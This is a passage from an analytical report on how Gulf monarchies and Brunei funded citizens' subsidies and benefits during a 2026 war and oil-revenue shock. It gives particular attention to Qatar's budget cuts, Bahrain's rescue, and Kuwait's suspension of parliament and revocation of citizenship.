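The Gulf governments appear to have spent more on their people in this crisis, having cut benefits in the one a decade earlier. This is weak evidence that provision survives a fall in income, because two of the three governments with published figures were better off than the year before, and Saudi oil revenue over the nine months was only 1 per cent lower. What the three hardest-hit governments did with their subsidies would be a much better test, but those governments have published no comparable figures. Qatar's oil and gas revenue fell by 97 per cent in the second quarter, and Kuwait passed a law allowing the government to borrow from its main savings fund.

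The rise in subsidies also reflects less generosity than the percentages suggest, because when a state fixes the price of fuel at home, the subsidy grows automatically as the world price rises. In Saudi Arabia, much of this cost does not appear in the budget's subsidy item, which was SR41.7 billion (about $11 billion) for the nine months. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, recorded another $44.7 billion in government compensation for selling some products below their reference price, up from $22.5 billion a year earlier. That $22.2 billion increase is more than three times the $6.7 billion that AGBI counts as extra support in Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Oman together.

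The Saudi government could have passed on some of the cost by raising domestic prices, as it had been doing until shortly before the war. Alexander (2026), in *GULF WEEKLY*, reports that Aramco raised the price of diesel by 8 per cent around the new year. A large wartime increase would have been much more painful. In 2015 oil was cheap, so governments needed the money and could end a fuel subsidy without a sharp rise in pump prices. In 2026 oil was expensive, which kept revenue up in the states that could still export and would have made full market prices very unpopular. Rulers may have made the same calculation in both cases, under opposite conditions.

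The war does not clearly explain the whole Saudi increase either. Deloitte's *MEcon Monthly Report July 2026* (2026) shows that subsidy spending fell from the first quarter to the second, which was the first full quarter of the war. The deficit was also largest in the first quarter, at SR125.7 billion.

Saudi Arabia borrowed to cover its budget shortfall. EnterpriseAM's *Saudi 9M 2026 budget deficit overshoots full-year forecast* (2026) reports a deficit of SR244.3 billion over nine months, against a planned SR165.4 billion for the whole year. Subsidies and social benefits together rose by about SR20 billion, less than a quarter of the total increase in spending. Public debt was 16.8 per cent higher than a year before, and financing costs, at SR54.8 billion, already exceeded spending on subsidies. Oil revenue fell by 23 per cent in the third quarter. If it stays low, the government will again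 have to decide whether to cut benefits, as it did in 2015, but with more debt to service.

The Emirates' approach fits Krane's argument better. They kept the market pricing adopted in 2015, and petrol prices rose in June and fell in July. Consumer prices in Dubai were 5.3 per cent higher in July than a year before, compared with 1.8 per cent in Saudi Arabia, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE, GCC inflation stays subdued in July despite Middle East conflict* (2026). The government also increased social benefits by a quarter, to $12.6 billion in six months. This looks like Krane's exchange of one privilege for another, but without a breakdown of who received the money, we cannot tell how many of the households paying higher prices also received more benefits.

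### Bahrain and its rescuers

Bahrain was already cutting back when the war began. In January it announced a 10 per cent tax on the profits of local companies, more expensive permits for foreign workers, and an end to natural gas subsidies for firms, as Semafor's *Bahrain tries to fix fiscal budget woes amid mounting debt* (2026) reports. It also planned new sewage fees and a 20 per cent cut in administrative costs. As in 2016, businesses and foreigners were to bear much of the burden.

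Iranian strikes during the war then damaged Bahrain's aluminium company and its state oil company, two of the firms that the government had hoped to tax. The central bank launched a scheme that let households and businesses defer loan and credit card payments for three months (Abdallah, *Bahrain central bank launches loan deferral programme to support the economy*). This gave families some relief at little immediate cost to the treasury, although they still owed the money.

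In April the Emirati and Bahraini central banks had agreed a five-year currency swap worth 20 billion dirhams, or about $5.4 billion. Bahrain could exchange its dinars for dirhams up to that limit but would later have to reverse the exchange, which made the swap more like a loan than a grant, though some reports counted it as financial support. Zawya's *Bahrain has not used UAE swap, in talks over F1 race* reports that Bahrain had not used the arrangement by July. The Emirates were also worried about running short of dollars. In April their central bank governor had raised a similar arrangement with American officials, even though the Emirates held reserves of $270 billion.

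Bahrain's central bank held $2.36 billion of foreign currency in September, 54 per cent less than in March. The IMF expected government debt to reach 152.4 per cent of GDP and the economy to shrink by 11.3 per cent in 2026. Khaberni's *البحرين فقدت نصف احتياطاتها منذ بدء حرب ايران* (2026) gives these figures and cites a Bloomberg report, based on five unnamed sources, that the Emirates would lead a new Gulf rescue. The donors had not agreed on its size or date.

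Analysts cited by Báo Mới think subsidy cuts could accompany the rescue of Bahrain. Its neighbours have their own reasons to prevent a default, including the risk that investors would lose confidence in the rest of the Gulf. They have much less interest in keeping petrol and electricity cheap for Bahraini families. Bahrainis can make trouble for their own government if it raises those prices. The government in Abu Dhabi may help decide whether Bahrain has to raise them, but Bahrainis have little to withhold from that government.

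## Qatar and Brunei: generous provision for few citizens

By the summer of 2026 Qatar had lost nearly all its income from gas, a bigger loss than Bahrain's, yet it needed no rescue. It has about 350,000 citizens and a sovereign wealth fund of roughly half a trillion dollars. Brunei, a sultanate on the north coast of Borneo that also lives on oil and gas, has about as many citizens and a much smaller fund. Both states have provided generously for their citizens for decades while giving them almost no formal say in government. If provision can be secure without bargaining power, it should be secure in these two states.

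### The arithmetic of small numbers

A ruler with few citizens and a lot of gas can make them comfortable and still keep most of the rent. Paying every citizen $20,000 a year would cost Qatar $7 billion, about 15 per cent of what its government earned from oil and gas in 2025. The same payment would cost Kuwait $31 billion, about half of a recent year's oil revenue. In Equatorial Guinea, it would cost 18 times the government's oil and gas revenue.

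The same division applies to savings. The Kuwait Investment Authority, which manages the Kuwaiti state's funds, holds about $1 trillion:

$1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,545,000 citizens ≈ $647,000 each

No Kuwaiti can withdraw that sum. It measures what the state could spend on each citizen if it chose to.

| | Qatar | Brunei | Kuwait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 350,000 | 340,000 | 1,545,000 |
| Resource revenue a year | $45.7bn | $2–3bn | $63bn |
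| Resource revenue per citizen | $131,000 | $6,000–9,000 | $41,000 |
| Fund assets | $500bn | $75bn | $1,000bn |
| Fund assets per citizen | $1.43m | $220,000 | $647,000 |
| Government spending a year | $60.7bn | $4.7bn | $75bn |
| Years of spending the fund could cover alone | 8 | 16 | 13 |
| The same, if the fund earns 4% a year | 10 | 26 | 19 |

Qatar's revenue is the most reliable figure here because the finance ministry publishes it every quarter. In 2025, revenue was 42.5 billion riyals in the first quarter (Maher and Abouhassira, *Qatar budget deficit hits $2.83bln as oil, gas revenue drops*, 2026), 34 billion in the second (Qatar News Agency, *Qatar Records QAR 0.8 Billion Budget Deficit in Q2 2025*, 2025), 43.4 billion in the third (*Katar bütçesi Hürmüz kriziyle ilk 9 ayda 54,3 milyar riyal açık verdi*, 2026) and 46.4 billion in the fourth (Qatar News Agency, *State General Budget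 Records QAR 5.3 Billion Deficit in Q4 2025*). Planned spending for 2026 comes from the Ministry of Finance's *Qatar State Budget 2026*.

The other inputs are estimates. The value of Qatar's fund comes from a Financial Times report summarised in *Qatar Implements Sweeping Spending Cuts Amid Regional Conflict* (Lion, 2026). The number of Qataris comes from *Refinancing the Rentier State* (Gengler, Shockley and Ewers, 2019) and has probably grown since. With 400,000 citizens, Qatar's revenue per citizen would be $114,000. Kuwait's revenue and spending are rounded figures for the financial year 2024–25. All the figures for Brunei are rough, because its investment agency does not publish its assets and its oil revenue varies widely from year to year.

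To find how long a fund would last with no other income, divide its assets F by annual spending S. If the remaining money earns a return r, the fund lasts

n = −ln(1 − rF/S) / ln(1 + r) years.

Qatar has by far the largest fund per citizen, but the fund would cover government spending for the shortest time because the government spends about $173,000 a year per citizen. Much of that goes on construction, defence and services that foreigners also use. *His Highness the Amir Approves 2026 General Budget*, from Qatar's Government Communications Office, lists 50 billion riyals ($13.7 billion) for health, education and social services combined. The fund alone could pay for these for 36 years. Adding the whole government wage bill, about 70 billion riyals, shortens this to 15 years, which is an underestimate because it counts the pay of teachers and nurses twice. The fund would therefore protect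 citizens for much longer if the government stopped construction before cutting salaries.

### What citizens receive and what say they have

Qataris get free schooling, health care, water and electricity. They pay no income tax, and many hold government jobs. They can also apply for land, marriage allowances and social allowances. Gengler and colleagues distinguish the services that every citizen can use from the benefits that depend on status and connections. A Qatari who wants land has to appeal to the royal court, and many are disappointed. Outsiders cannot easily see the rules for these appeals. Merchant, tribal and religious elites have better access to contracts and senior posts.

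The ruling family takes its share of the revenue first. Under British administration, ruling families received about a third of Gulf oil revenue, and Gengler and colleagues cite recent research suggesting that the share may still be similar. If so, the average of $131,000 in the table is about 50% higher than the average available to everyone else.

Qatar's constitution, which took effect in 2005, provided for elections to 30 of the 45 seats on the Shura Council, a largely advisory legislature. Qataris voted for those members once, in October 2021, under a law that excluded many citizens whose families had settled after 1930. In a November 2024 referendum, voters approved an amendment that ended the elections, and the Emir now appoints every member.

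Bruneians also have free or nearly free health care and schooling, subsidised fuel, rice and housing, and no personal income tax. They have even less say in government than Qataris. In 1962 the left-leaning Brunei People's Party won almost every seat in the country's first elections. Its armed wing rebelled that December, partly to stop Brunei from joining Malaysia, and British troops defeated it within days. The Sultan declared a state of emergency, which the government has renewed every two years since. Bruneians last voted for members of their legislature in 1965.

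Brunei's 1962 revolt was what Eibl and Hertog call a centre-seeking threat, an attempt to take over the state, and it may have encouraged later generosity. It cannot explain how provision began, because Brunei introduced a universal old-age pension in 1955, a year before the party behind the revolt existed. Qatar fits their argument even less well, because it had strikes and protests in 1963 but no lasting movement to take over the state. Their theory would lead us to expect its rulers to neglect their citizens.

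### Brunei's two oil shocks

Brunei kept its main benefits when oil prices fell in 2014–16. The economy shrank and the budget went deep into deficit, but the government drew on its savings, cut capital projects and limited hiring. It did not introduce an income tax. When prices collapsed again in 2020, it ran another large deficit and added temporary help, including deferred loan repayments and wage subsidies for small firms.

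The recruitment freeze mainly hurt people still waiting for the government jobs their parents already had. By 2017 more than a quarter of young Bruneians in the labour force were unemployed, in a country where many families expect a government career. A freeze takes nothing from anyone already on the payroll, and the people it hurts have no common employer or date around which to organise. Benefits can therefore look secure in the budget while each new generation receives less.

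### Qatar during the blockade and the war

In June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut transport and trade links with Qatar. Qatar's investment fund brought home more than $20 billion to steady the economy, according to Lion. But Qatar kept exporting gas throughout, so the blockade tested its banks and food supplies more than its ability to pay for benefits.

In the war of 2026, Iranian strikes damaged Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas export complex, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz stopped most shipments. Hydrocarbon revenue in the second quarter fell to about 1 billion riyals from 34 billion a year earlier, a drop that Khaleej Times put at 97 per cent. Total revenue fell by only 57 per cent, to the 25.6 billion riyals reported in Qatar News Agency's *State Budget Posts QAR 21.2 Billion Deficit in Q2 2026* (2026). Non-oil revenue appears to arrive mostly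 in the second quarter. It was 25.8 billion riyals in that quarter of 2025 and between 5 and 6 billion in each of the next two quarters.

The third quarter was therefore worse for the budget, although some gas exports had resumed. Oil and gas brought in 10.7 billion riyals, still 75 per cent below the previous year, and total revenue was only 17.1 billion. Over nine months revenue fell by 49 per cent and spending by 16 per cent, leaving a deficit of 54.3 billion riyals ($14.9 billion). That was two and a half times the deficit the government had planned for the whole year, but only about 3 per cent of the fund's assets.

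The latest figures, from Sky News Arabia's *قطر تسجل عجزا 6.25 مليار دولار في الربع الثالث من 2026* (2026), show where the government saved money compared with the last quarter before the war.

| Billion riyals | Q4 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Change, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 17.6 | 17.6 | 16.9 | −4% |
| Other current spending | 22.1 | 19.7 | 15.4 | −30% |
| Major capital projects | 15.5 | 8.7 | 6.9 | −56% |
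| Minor capital spending | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −57% |
| Total | 56.9 | 46.9 | 39.9 | −30% |

Spending may normally rise at the end of the year, which would exaggerate these falls. But the order is the same when measured from the first-quarter figures in Asharq Al-Awsat's *العجز المالي في قطر يقفز بـ106 % إلى 5.83 مليار دولار* (2026): salaries fell by 6 per cent, other current spending by 19 per cent and major projects by about a third.

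In August the Financial Times reported deeper cuts, with Qatar reducing the budgets of government departments by up to 30 per cent and overseas aid by nearly 85 per cent, according to Outlook Business' *Iran War's Biggest Economic Casualty*. The government's spokesman, Majed al-Ansari, called the report inaccurate but did not deny a 30 per cent cut. He said the cut was a temporary precaution and applied only to operating costs, according to Al Jazeera's *قطر تؤكد استمرار مشاريع التنمية الوطنية دون توقف* (2026). The Peninsula's *Talk of 30% budgets reduction related to precautionary measures* (2026) likewise reports that salaries and capital projects were exempt.

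The budget is consistent with what he said about salaries. But spending on development projects had more than halved, which is harder to reconcile with his assurance that they were going ahead as planned. Some of that fall may be because work was finished or materials could not get through the strait.

Contractors, government departments and foreign aid recipients have therefore absorbed most of the known cuts. The Emir told the Shura Council in October that essential services had not suffered, according to The National's *Qatar's government revenue fell 42% in first half due to Iran war* (2026). The budget doesn't show whether this is true, because a cut in operating costs could mean fewer consultants and trips abroad or fewer medicines and school supplies.

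Qatar's government also had good reason to see the loss as temporary. The IMF expected the economy to shrink by 15.6 per cent in 2026 and grow by 18.8 per cent in 2027. The credit-rating agency Fitch expected budget surpluses from 2027, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, helped by an expansion of the North Field gas field that is due to raise Qatar's liquefied gas capacity from 77 to 126 million tonnes a year. The decline in output had eased to 11.8 per cent by the third quarter, according to Arab News' *Qatar's real GDP contraction eases to 11.8% in Q3* (2026). A ruler who expects his income to recover within a year or two can keep paying benefits at little risk to his fortune. But officials were considering substantial further cuts for 2027 if the crisis lasted into the final quarter, according to Tarik Yousef of the Middle East Council on Global Affairs, a research institute.

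### Which benefits Qataris would keep

A decade earlier, in early 2016, with oil at about $27 a barrel, Gengler and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 812 Qatari citizens by telephone about their priorities. People in rich Gulf states tend to call every benefit essential when asked about each in turn, so interviewers asked respondents which of two randomly assembled pairs they would rather keep, such as free electricity and government jobs or free health care and no taxes. Each respondent made three such choices about benefits and three about areas of state spending.

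Because the computer combined the items at random, the researchers could estimate how much each item added to a pair's chance of being chosen. Pairing also let people reject Qatar's foreign interventions without saying so outright, which is useful where criticising the state can be a crime. The effects below are in percentage points.

| Area of state spending | Effect | Citizens' benefit | Effect |
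|---|---|---|---|
| Health | +18 | Free education | +13 |
| Education | +17 | Free health care | +9 |
| Social insurance | +3 | Free water and electricity | +8 |
| Infrastructure | +3 | Government jobs | +4 |
| Defence | +2 | Land allotment | 0 |
| International investment | −10 | Social allowance | −6 |
| Culture | −11 | No taxes | −9 |
| Involvement in regional crises | −24 | Marriage allowance | −18 |

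A negative figure means that people ranked an item below the others, not that they wanted to abolish it. Gengler and colleagues argue that ordinary citizens prefer benefits they can be sure of getting. This is supported by the finding that land made no difference to people's choices, even though it is worth a great deal to whoever receives it. But the experiments cannot separate how reliable a benefit is from how useful it is, and people might well rank schools and hospitals first if every benefit were equally certain.

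The experiments also forced respondents to choose between two sets of priorities, so in 2017 the researchers surveyed 788 Qataris about four ways of reducing the deficit: lower public salaries, lower allowances, a tax on goods and services, or charges for water and electricity. Interviewers recorded anyone who rejected all four. Gengler and colleagues conclude from the two surveys that services open to everyone do more than private favours to uphold the arrangement between ruler and citizens.

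The cuts of 2026 partly follow the priorities Qataris reported in the 2016 survey. The government cut overseas aid, which is close to the foreign spending they valued least. It protected salaries most carefully, although job opportunities were only a middling priority in the survey. Cutting an existing salary might have angered people more than that ranking suggests. Respondents also ranked international investment low, but a decade later those investments allowed the state to keep paying for the schools and hospitals that respondents had ranked first.

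### The foreign majority

Qatar has about 3.2 million residents, roughly nine in ten of them foreigners. Foreigners build its roads, staff its shops and homes, and do much of the work in the gas industry. Oil and gas revenue in 2025 comes to about $131,000 per citizen, but only about $14,000 per resident. Qatar can be so generous to its citizens because most of its workers have no claim on the rent.

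Foreigners can use some public services, but they have no right to the land, allowances or protected government jobs that citizens receive. Since 2021, Qatar's minimum wage has been 1,000 riyals ($275) a month, plus food and housing or an allowance to cover them. Reforms in 2020 let foreign workers change jobs without their employer's permission, but they still need a sponsor and cannot form trade unions. If they all stopped work, they could halt the economy, but a worker who strikes alone risks losing the right to stay in the country.

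In June 2020 Qatar's finance ministry told state bodies to cut monthly spending on non-Qatari staff by 30 per cent, through lower wages or redundancies. In August 2026 al-Ansari named the salaries of both citizens and residents as a priority. The published wage bill fell slightly in the third quarter, but it does not separate the two groups, so it does not show which of them was affected.

Foreigners make up a smaller share of the population in Brunei than in Qatar. Brunei also has thousands of stateless permanent residents, many of them born there and of Chinese descent, who do not receive all the benefits that citizens do.

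### Why provision has lasted

Low cost explains part of this record. Qatar's ruler can satisfy 350,000 people without giving up his own wealth, and he can cut a great deal of other spending before their living standards suffer. But provision costs more than one might expect for so few citizens. Health, education and social services alone were to take almost a third of oil and gas revenue in the 2026 budget, and the government had planned a deficit before the war began. A small population also has fewer people who could resist a cut. Equatorial Guinea's population is small too, yet its rulers provided very little.

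Kinship might make rulers more generous. In a country of a few hundred thousand citizens, marriage and tribe connect many families to the court, and a minister is likely to hear complaints from his own cousins. The same ties can lead to exclusion. After a failed coup in Qatar in 1996, the government began stripping members of the Ghufran clan of their nationality because it linked some of them to the plot, and in 2004–05 it did the same to thousands more. They lost public jobs, housing and free health care along with their passports. The government later restored citizenship to many of them, though some remained stateless. Qatar was growing richer quickly when it revoked their citizenship, so neither falling revenue nor the cost of providing for them can explain the decision.

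Savings best explain what happened to most citizens in 2026. At the pace of the first nine months, the deficit would use up the fund in about 25 years, not counting investment returns. Qatar's government has therefore not yet had to choose between cutting citizens' benefits and spending a large part of its wealth. Brunei has come closer to that choice, with lower revenue per citizen and repeated deficits since 2014. So far its government has kept benefits for people who already had them but let young people wait longer for public jobs.

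## Kuwait: an elected parliament suspended and citizenship withdrawn

Kuwaitis had more formal power than Qataris or Bruneians. Their elected National Assembly could reject government bills, question ministers and pass votes of no confidence, as ICWA's *Who your daddy isn't* explains, and the constitution required it to confirm each new crown prince. According to Noh's *Kuwait's Suspended Parliament* (2024), citizens of the other Gulf monarchies had no comparable rights. Kuwait is therefore the best Gulf case for testing whether votes make state provision more secure. However, the emir appointed the government and could dissolve the assembly.

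### What the assembly defended

Most working Kuwaitis are on the public payroll and pay no income tax, so candidates for the assembly had good reason to promise higher salaries and continued cheap electricity. Salaries and subsidies take up 80 per cent of the state budget, according to *Kuwait plans new citizenship law following crackdown* (Sergie, 2026).

When oil prices fell after 2014, the assembly accepted higher electricity and water prices for businesses and for the apartments where most foreigners live, but it exempted citizens' own homes. The government raised petrol prices without the assembly in September 2016. The emir dissolved the assembly the next month, during the dispute that followed, and voters then elected many opposition candidates. The six Gulf monarchies had also agreed to introduce a value-added tax, but Kuwait did not introduce one while its assembly sat.

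These were real successes for Kuwaiti voters. But a long dispute over government borrowing showed that the assembly had no similar success in deciding how the state would pay for what it had protected.

### The debt law, 2017–2021

In 2017 the government sold bonds worth about 2.5 billion dinars ($8 billion). Its legal authority to borrow ran out that October, and it needed the assembly to pass a new law before it could sell any more. A bill was still pending more than two years later, according to the IMF's *Kuwait* (2020). Meanwhile the government was running a deficit of about 8 per cent of GDP, not counting its investment income, and its spending kept rising.

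Kuwait was rich, but the government could not legally spend most of its wealth. The Kuwait Investment Authority manages two funds. The General Reserve Fund serves as the treasury, and the much larger Future Generations Fund is meant to replace oil income one day. The 1976 law on the second fund, as published by the Kuwait Investment Authority (2018), set aside 10 per cent of state revenue for it each year and prohibited withdrawing "any amount". At the end of 2019 the two funds together held more than 410 per cent of GDP. The General Reserve Fund had fallen to 56 per cent of GDP by June 2019, and only assets worth 24 per cent of GDP could be spent quickly, enough to cover the existing deficit for about three years.

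The fall in oil prices in 2020 left the government with much less time to secure funding. In August the finance minister told the assembly that the treasury could not pay salaries beyond October. The borrowing bill would have let the government borrow up to $65 billion, but the assembly still did not pass it. Many members suspected that ministers would waste the money.

The government still paid public employees. It began swapping its best remaining assets for cash from the Future Generations Fund, Gulf Business reports. This gave the treasury money from the fund without formally breaking the ban on withdrawals. According to Kuwaiti newspapers cited by Zawya, the government took nearly 7.5 billion dinars from the fund in 2021 to cover its deficit.

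The assembly could block borrowing, and its members made taxes and pay cuts politically dangerous, but nobody could make the government live within its income. The state paid for current benefits by running down its treasury and then by using savings intended for later generations, who had no vote in 2020. The members had a serious argument for refusing to approve borrowing, since control over it was one of their few means of holding an appointed government to account.

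### Government by decree since May 2024

Emir Meshal al-Ahmad al-Sabah came to power in December 2023. He dissolved the assembly on 15 February 2024 for addressing him in what the Amiri Diwan's *Amiri decree dissolves Nat'l Assembly* calls "improper terms". Kuwaitis elected a new assembly in April, in their fourth election in four years. He dissolved it on 10 May, before it had met, and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, promising a review of the democratic process.

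The assembly had already been dissolved ten times since 2006, by Noh's count, but a dissolution normally leads to an election. This time the emir and his government took over the power to make laws, and International IDEA's *Kuwait's Emir dissolves parliament and suspends part of the Constitution* (2024) finds no clear procedure for bringing the assembly back. Earlier emirs had suspended it in 1976 and 1986, and it eventually returned both times.

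In March 2025, less than a year after suspending parliament, the emir settled the borrowing dispute by issuing Decree-Law 60, which lets the government owe up to 30 billion dinars (about $99 billion) and issue debt with maturities of up to 50 years. By June 2026 the government had sold bonds worth nearly 7.1 billion dinars, according to Zawya. Its 2026–27 budget planned spending of 26.1 billion dinars against revenue of 16.3 billion, a deficit of 9.8 billion. If it borrowed that much each year, it would reach the debt ceiling in a little over two years.

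The war of 2026 made the position worse. Kuwait exported no crude oil in April, for the first time since 1991, according to Alhurra's *War Opens the Gulf’s ‘Vaults of the Future’*. On 1 September the official gazette published a decree that allows the treasury to borrow from the Future Generations Fund. Arab News reports two caps:

- New loans in one financial year may not exceed the fund's average annual return over the last five audited years.
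- All outstanding loans together may not exceed 10 per cent of the fund's net assets.

Suppose the fund holds $900 billion and has earned an average of 6 per cent a year. The government could borrow $54 billion in the first year but only $36 billion in the second, when it would reach the overall limit of $90 billion. That would cover almost three years of the planned deficit of about $32 billion a year. The caps therefore protect most of the fund, but the government could still avoid cuts for several years, especially as it can also sell bonds.

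The treasury must repay the loans first whenever the budget returns to surplus, and writing them off requires new legislation. When the assembly sat, the government would have had to persuade elected members to pass it. Now the Cabinet approves each loan (Bernama, 2026), and the emir can change the law by decree. This is the commitment problem again, because future Kuwaitis have to trust a promise that the emir can revoke. A sitting assembly might not have kept the promise any better, given how the dispute of 2020 ended.

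So far the emir has not used his new freedom to make large cuts in citizens' benefits. *Kuwait after May 2024* (2026), a policy brief from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, finds that Kuwait has kept the purest form of the rentier model in the Gulf and diversified more slowly than its neighbours. The absence of large cuts counts against the idea that the assembly alone had kept benefits in place. But the emir, like Qatar's ruler, can still pay for benefits without giving up much of the state's wealth.

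### Who counts as a Kuwaiti

Most benefits depend on citizenship, however, and the emir has taken it away from tens of thousands of people. Kuwait's Nationality Law of 1959 distinguishes citizens "by origin", whose families had settled in Kuwait before 1920 and stayed, from people who became citizens later. Town dwellers usually had birth certificates and land documents to prove their origins, but Bedouin families, who moved with their herds and kept few written records, often did not.

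Kuwait's rulers have widened the citizen body when they needed support. According to New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate*, Sheikh Jaber al-Ali wanted the assembly to confirm him as crown prince in the 1960s and 1970s, so he had large numbers of Bedouin registered as citizens by origin, which let them vote and stand for election. The Bedouin share of voters rose from 21 per cent in 1963 to 45 per cent in 1975. After Iraq occupied Kuwait in 1990, the ruling family wanted international support and democratic legitimacy. The assembly gave the children of naturalised citizens full status in 1994 and gave women the vote in 2005.

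Bedouin members of the assembly later became the core of the opposition. An emir who governs without an assembly does not need their votes and has fewer reasons to tolerate how their families became citizens. The timing fits this reading but does not prove what the emir intended.

The assembly had also missed a chance to make citizenship more secure. After the 2016 election, some members proposed giving the courts the power to revoke it. The Group of 80, a lobby of Kuwaitis with founding nationality, campaigned against the proposal and defeated it. The Middle East Institute expected the assembly to resist naturalising more people because they would dilute the benefits of existing citizens. About 120,000 stateless people, known as Bidoon, live in Kuwait, many from families that have been there for generations. Some opposition members took up their cause, without success.

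The revocations began in March 2024, between the two dissolutions. The first eleven people to lose their citizenship included the exiled founder of an Islamist party. The government set up a telephone line for reporting suspected forgers and dual nationals. The number of revocations grew rapidly from October, after the second dissolution.

The law now allows revocation for fraud, for holding a second nationality without permission, and for acts against the "supreme interests" of the state, according to The National's *Kuwait’s mass citizenship revocations explained*. Officials can also revoke citizenship granted for outstanding service or through a relative if they decide the grant is no longer valid. The singer Nawal al-Kuwaitiya and the actor Dawood Hussein lost their citizenship this way. The interior minister, Sheikh Fahad Yusuf al-Sabah, said artists had already been paid for their work.

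Women who had become Kuwaiti by marrying Kuwaiti men are the largest group to lose citizenship. In December 2024 the government abolished this route to citizenship and applied the change to women who had already used it, in some cases decades before. The Newsroom Initiative, an independent project that tracks decrees in the gazette, estimated that 31,703 of them lost their nationality between 12 December 2024 and 8 February 2025. The local press reported official figures of nearly 29,000. Most had given up their original nationality, as Kuwaiti law required, so the decision left them stateless. One woman told New Lines Magazine that she had waited 20 years for political rights and lost her citizenship just as she was about to get them.

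In 2026 the government put much of this practice into a new law, Decree-Law 52. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) says the law was published and took effect on 13 April, and Arab Times' *Revised law redefines who qualifies as Kuwaiti citizen* (2026) reported it that day. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026) dates its publication to 10 May, which appears to be a mistake.

Under the new law, a woman who became Kuwaiti by marriage and has no children loses her citizenship if her husband dies or the marriage ends. Anyone naturalised must renounce other nationalities within three months. Another decree, in August, barred all naturalised citizens from voting, although there is no sitting assembly and the government has not called an election. IMI Daily's *Kuwait Bars All Naturalized Citizens From Voting or Holding Parliamentary Office* notes that they could previously vote after 30 years.

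### Losing benefits and keeping some of them

Kuwaiti citizens have access to public jobs and are entitled to free health care and education, subsidised housing and utilities, interest-free marriage loans and monthly food rations. Under Decree-Law 52, anyone who loses citizenship also loses every privilege that came with it, according to Maatietopalvelu's *Obtaining and losing Kuwaiti citizenship* (2026), a report by the Finnish immigration authorities. New Lines Magazine's reporters met a mother who had lived on a state allowance for widows and housewives and did not know how she would pay the rent without it.

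The government has softened the rule for people who acquired citizenship lawfully. From June 2025 it gave women naturalised by marriage a year to obtain another nationality, usually the one they had given up. They had to show within three months that they had started the process, or lose their remaining benefits. Those who succeeded were to receive an identity card stating that they should be treated as Kuwaitis. In February 2026 the interior minister said that more than 60 per cent of these women had regained their original nationality (ARY News, *Kuwait to enact new citizenship law*, 2026).

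The Cabinet extended the arrangement in June 2026. It approved 22 rights for the women, for people naturalised for outstanding service or under the 1965 census, and for the children of Kuwaiti mothers, the Kuwaiti newspaper Al-Jarida reported in *مجلس الوزراء يعتمد 22 مزية وحقاً للمسحوبة جنسياتهم* (الشرهان, 2026). They can keep their homes, free medical treatment, social assistance and school places. They can also stay in government jobs, but only on special contracts and not as managers or supervisors. People the state accuses of forgery do not get these rights.

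On paper, many of these people keep much of what they had. But the government can stop all of it at once if they don't obtain another nationality or recognised document within a year, if a court convicts them of insulting the emir, or if officials decide they have disturbed public order or morals. The interior minister had earlier said that only women with a clean "security file" would get their privileges back. Like citizens, these people risk prosecution if they criticise the emir, but they also risk losing their family's health care. Most of the women New Lines Magazine's reporters approached agreed to an interview and later withdrew.

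Appeals offer little protection. The government opened an online portal for complaints in May 2025, with an August deadline for women naturalised by marriage. Complaints go to a committee that answers to the Cabinet, which also approves revocations. The committee had not restored anyone's citizenship, according to a February 2026 report by the Global Citizenship Observatory that Maatietopalvelu cites. Decree-Law 52 then classified nationality decisions as acts of sovereignty, which no court may review.

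### How many people have lost citizenship

The figures in circulation measure different things.

| Figure | Date | Origin | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50,000 | August 2025 | Interior minister | People whose citizenship the state had revoked |
| 71,059 | 15 April 2026 | Newsroom Initiative | Cases in decrees published in the gazette |
| 250,000–300,000 | April 2026 | An unnamed Kuwaiti academic | Named people plus wives, children and grandchildren |

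The first two figures are compatible because the campaign continued for the eight months between them. The second equals 4.6 per cent of Kuwait's citizens. Then in June the government revoked the citizenship of another 2,192 people without giving legal grounds, The National reports.

The third figure, which would mean that up to one Kuwaiti in five had lost citizenship, is much less certain. New Lines Magazine found other people who agreed with the academic's estimate, and human rights groups have repeated it, but nobody has published a count of dependants. A rough check suggests that the estimate may be too high. The 31,703 women naturalised by marriage would rarely take their children's citizenship with them, because children inherit it from their Kuwaiti fathers. Each of the remaining 39,000 or so cases would therefore have to include between four and five dependants on average for the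 total to reach 250,000, and almost six for it to reach 300,000. Large families with grandchildren could produce such numbers, but many of these people must have had fewer dependants. The government could settle the question, but it has stopped publishing totals.

Revocations on this scale also distort the usual measures of provision. If the state revoked the citizenship of 71,059 people and left its spending unchanged, spending per citizen would rise by 4.8 per cent. With 300,000 revocations, it would rise by 24 per cent. A study that measured only benefits per citizen would record an improvement in either case, because it would no longer include the people who had lost the most. In Saudi Arabia and Bahrain, citizenship largely protected people when foreigners paid more, but Kuwait's government has taken that status away from some of its citizens.

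### Fraud, politics and money

The government says it is correcting old abuses. The interior minister says that cooperation with other countries has exposed many forgers, according to The National's *Everyone 'under review' as Kuwait revokes citizenship of nearly 50,000 people* (2025). Kuwait prohibits dual nationality, and some people did obtain citizenship dishonestly. New Lines Magazine describes a shepherd who gave an official three sheep and received the identity of an applicant who couldn't be found. In another case, a man used his dead son's name to register a boy who worked for him.

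But fraud cannot explain most of the revocations. According to New Lines Magazine, most of those who lost citizenship had obtained it legally. The 31,703 women alone make up about 45 per cent of the gazette cases. Critics also point to political targets. In July 2026 the emir revoked the citizenship of six people. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Authorities continue to use nationality as a political weapon against dissidents* (2026) identifies five of them as peaceful activists in exile. A former member of the assembly told New Lines Magazine that the real target was Kuwaiti democracy, while a young Bedouin man thought officials were simply applying a law that had never suited Kuwaiti society.

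The evidence of a financial motive is weak. The closest official statement came in February 2026, when the interior minister said that changes to the citizenship law would help prevent abuse of welfare benefits. He was objecting to people receiving benefits they were not entitled to, and did not say that the state needed to save money. Bilal (2025) reports that a group of Kuwaiti economists and politicians welcomed lower spending on housing, salaries and allowances, but they were not speaking for the government. Gulf News' *Kuwait mulls recovering state funds from fake citizens* reports that the authorities considered reclaiming money already paid to people who had lost their citizenship.

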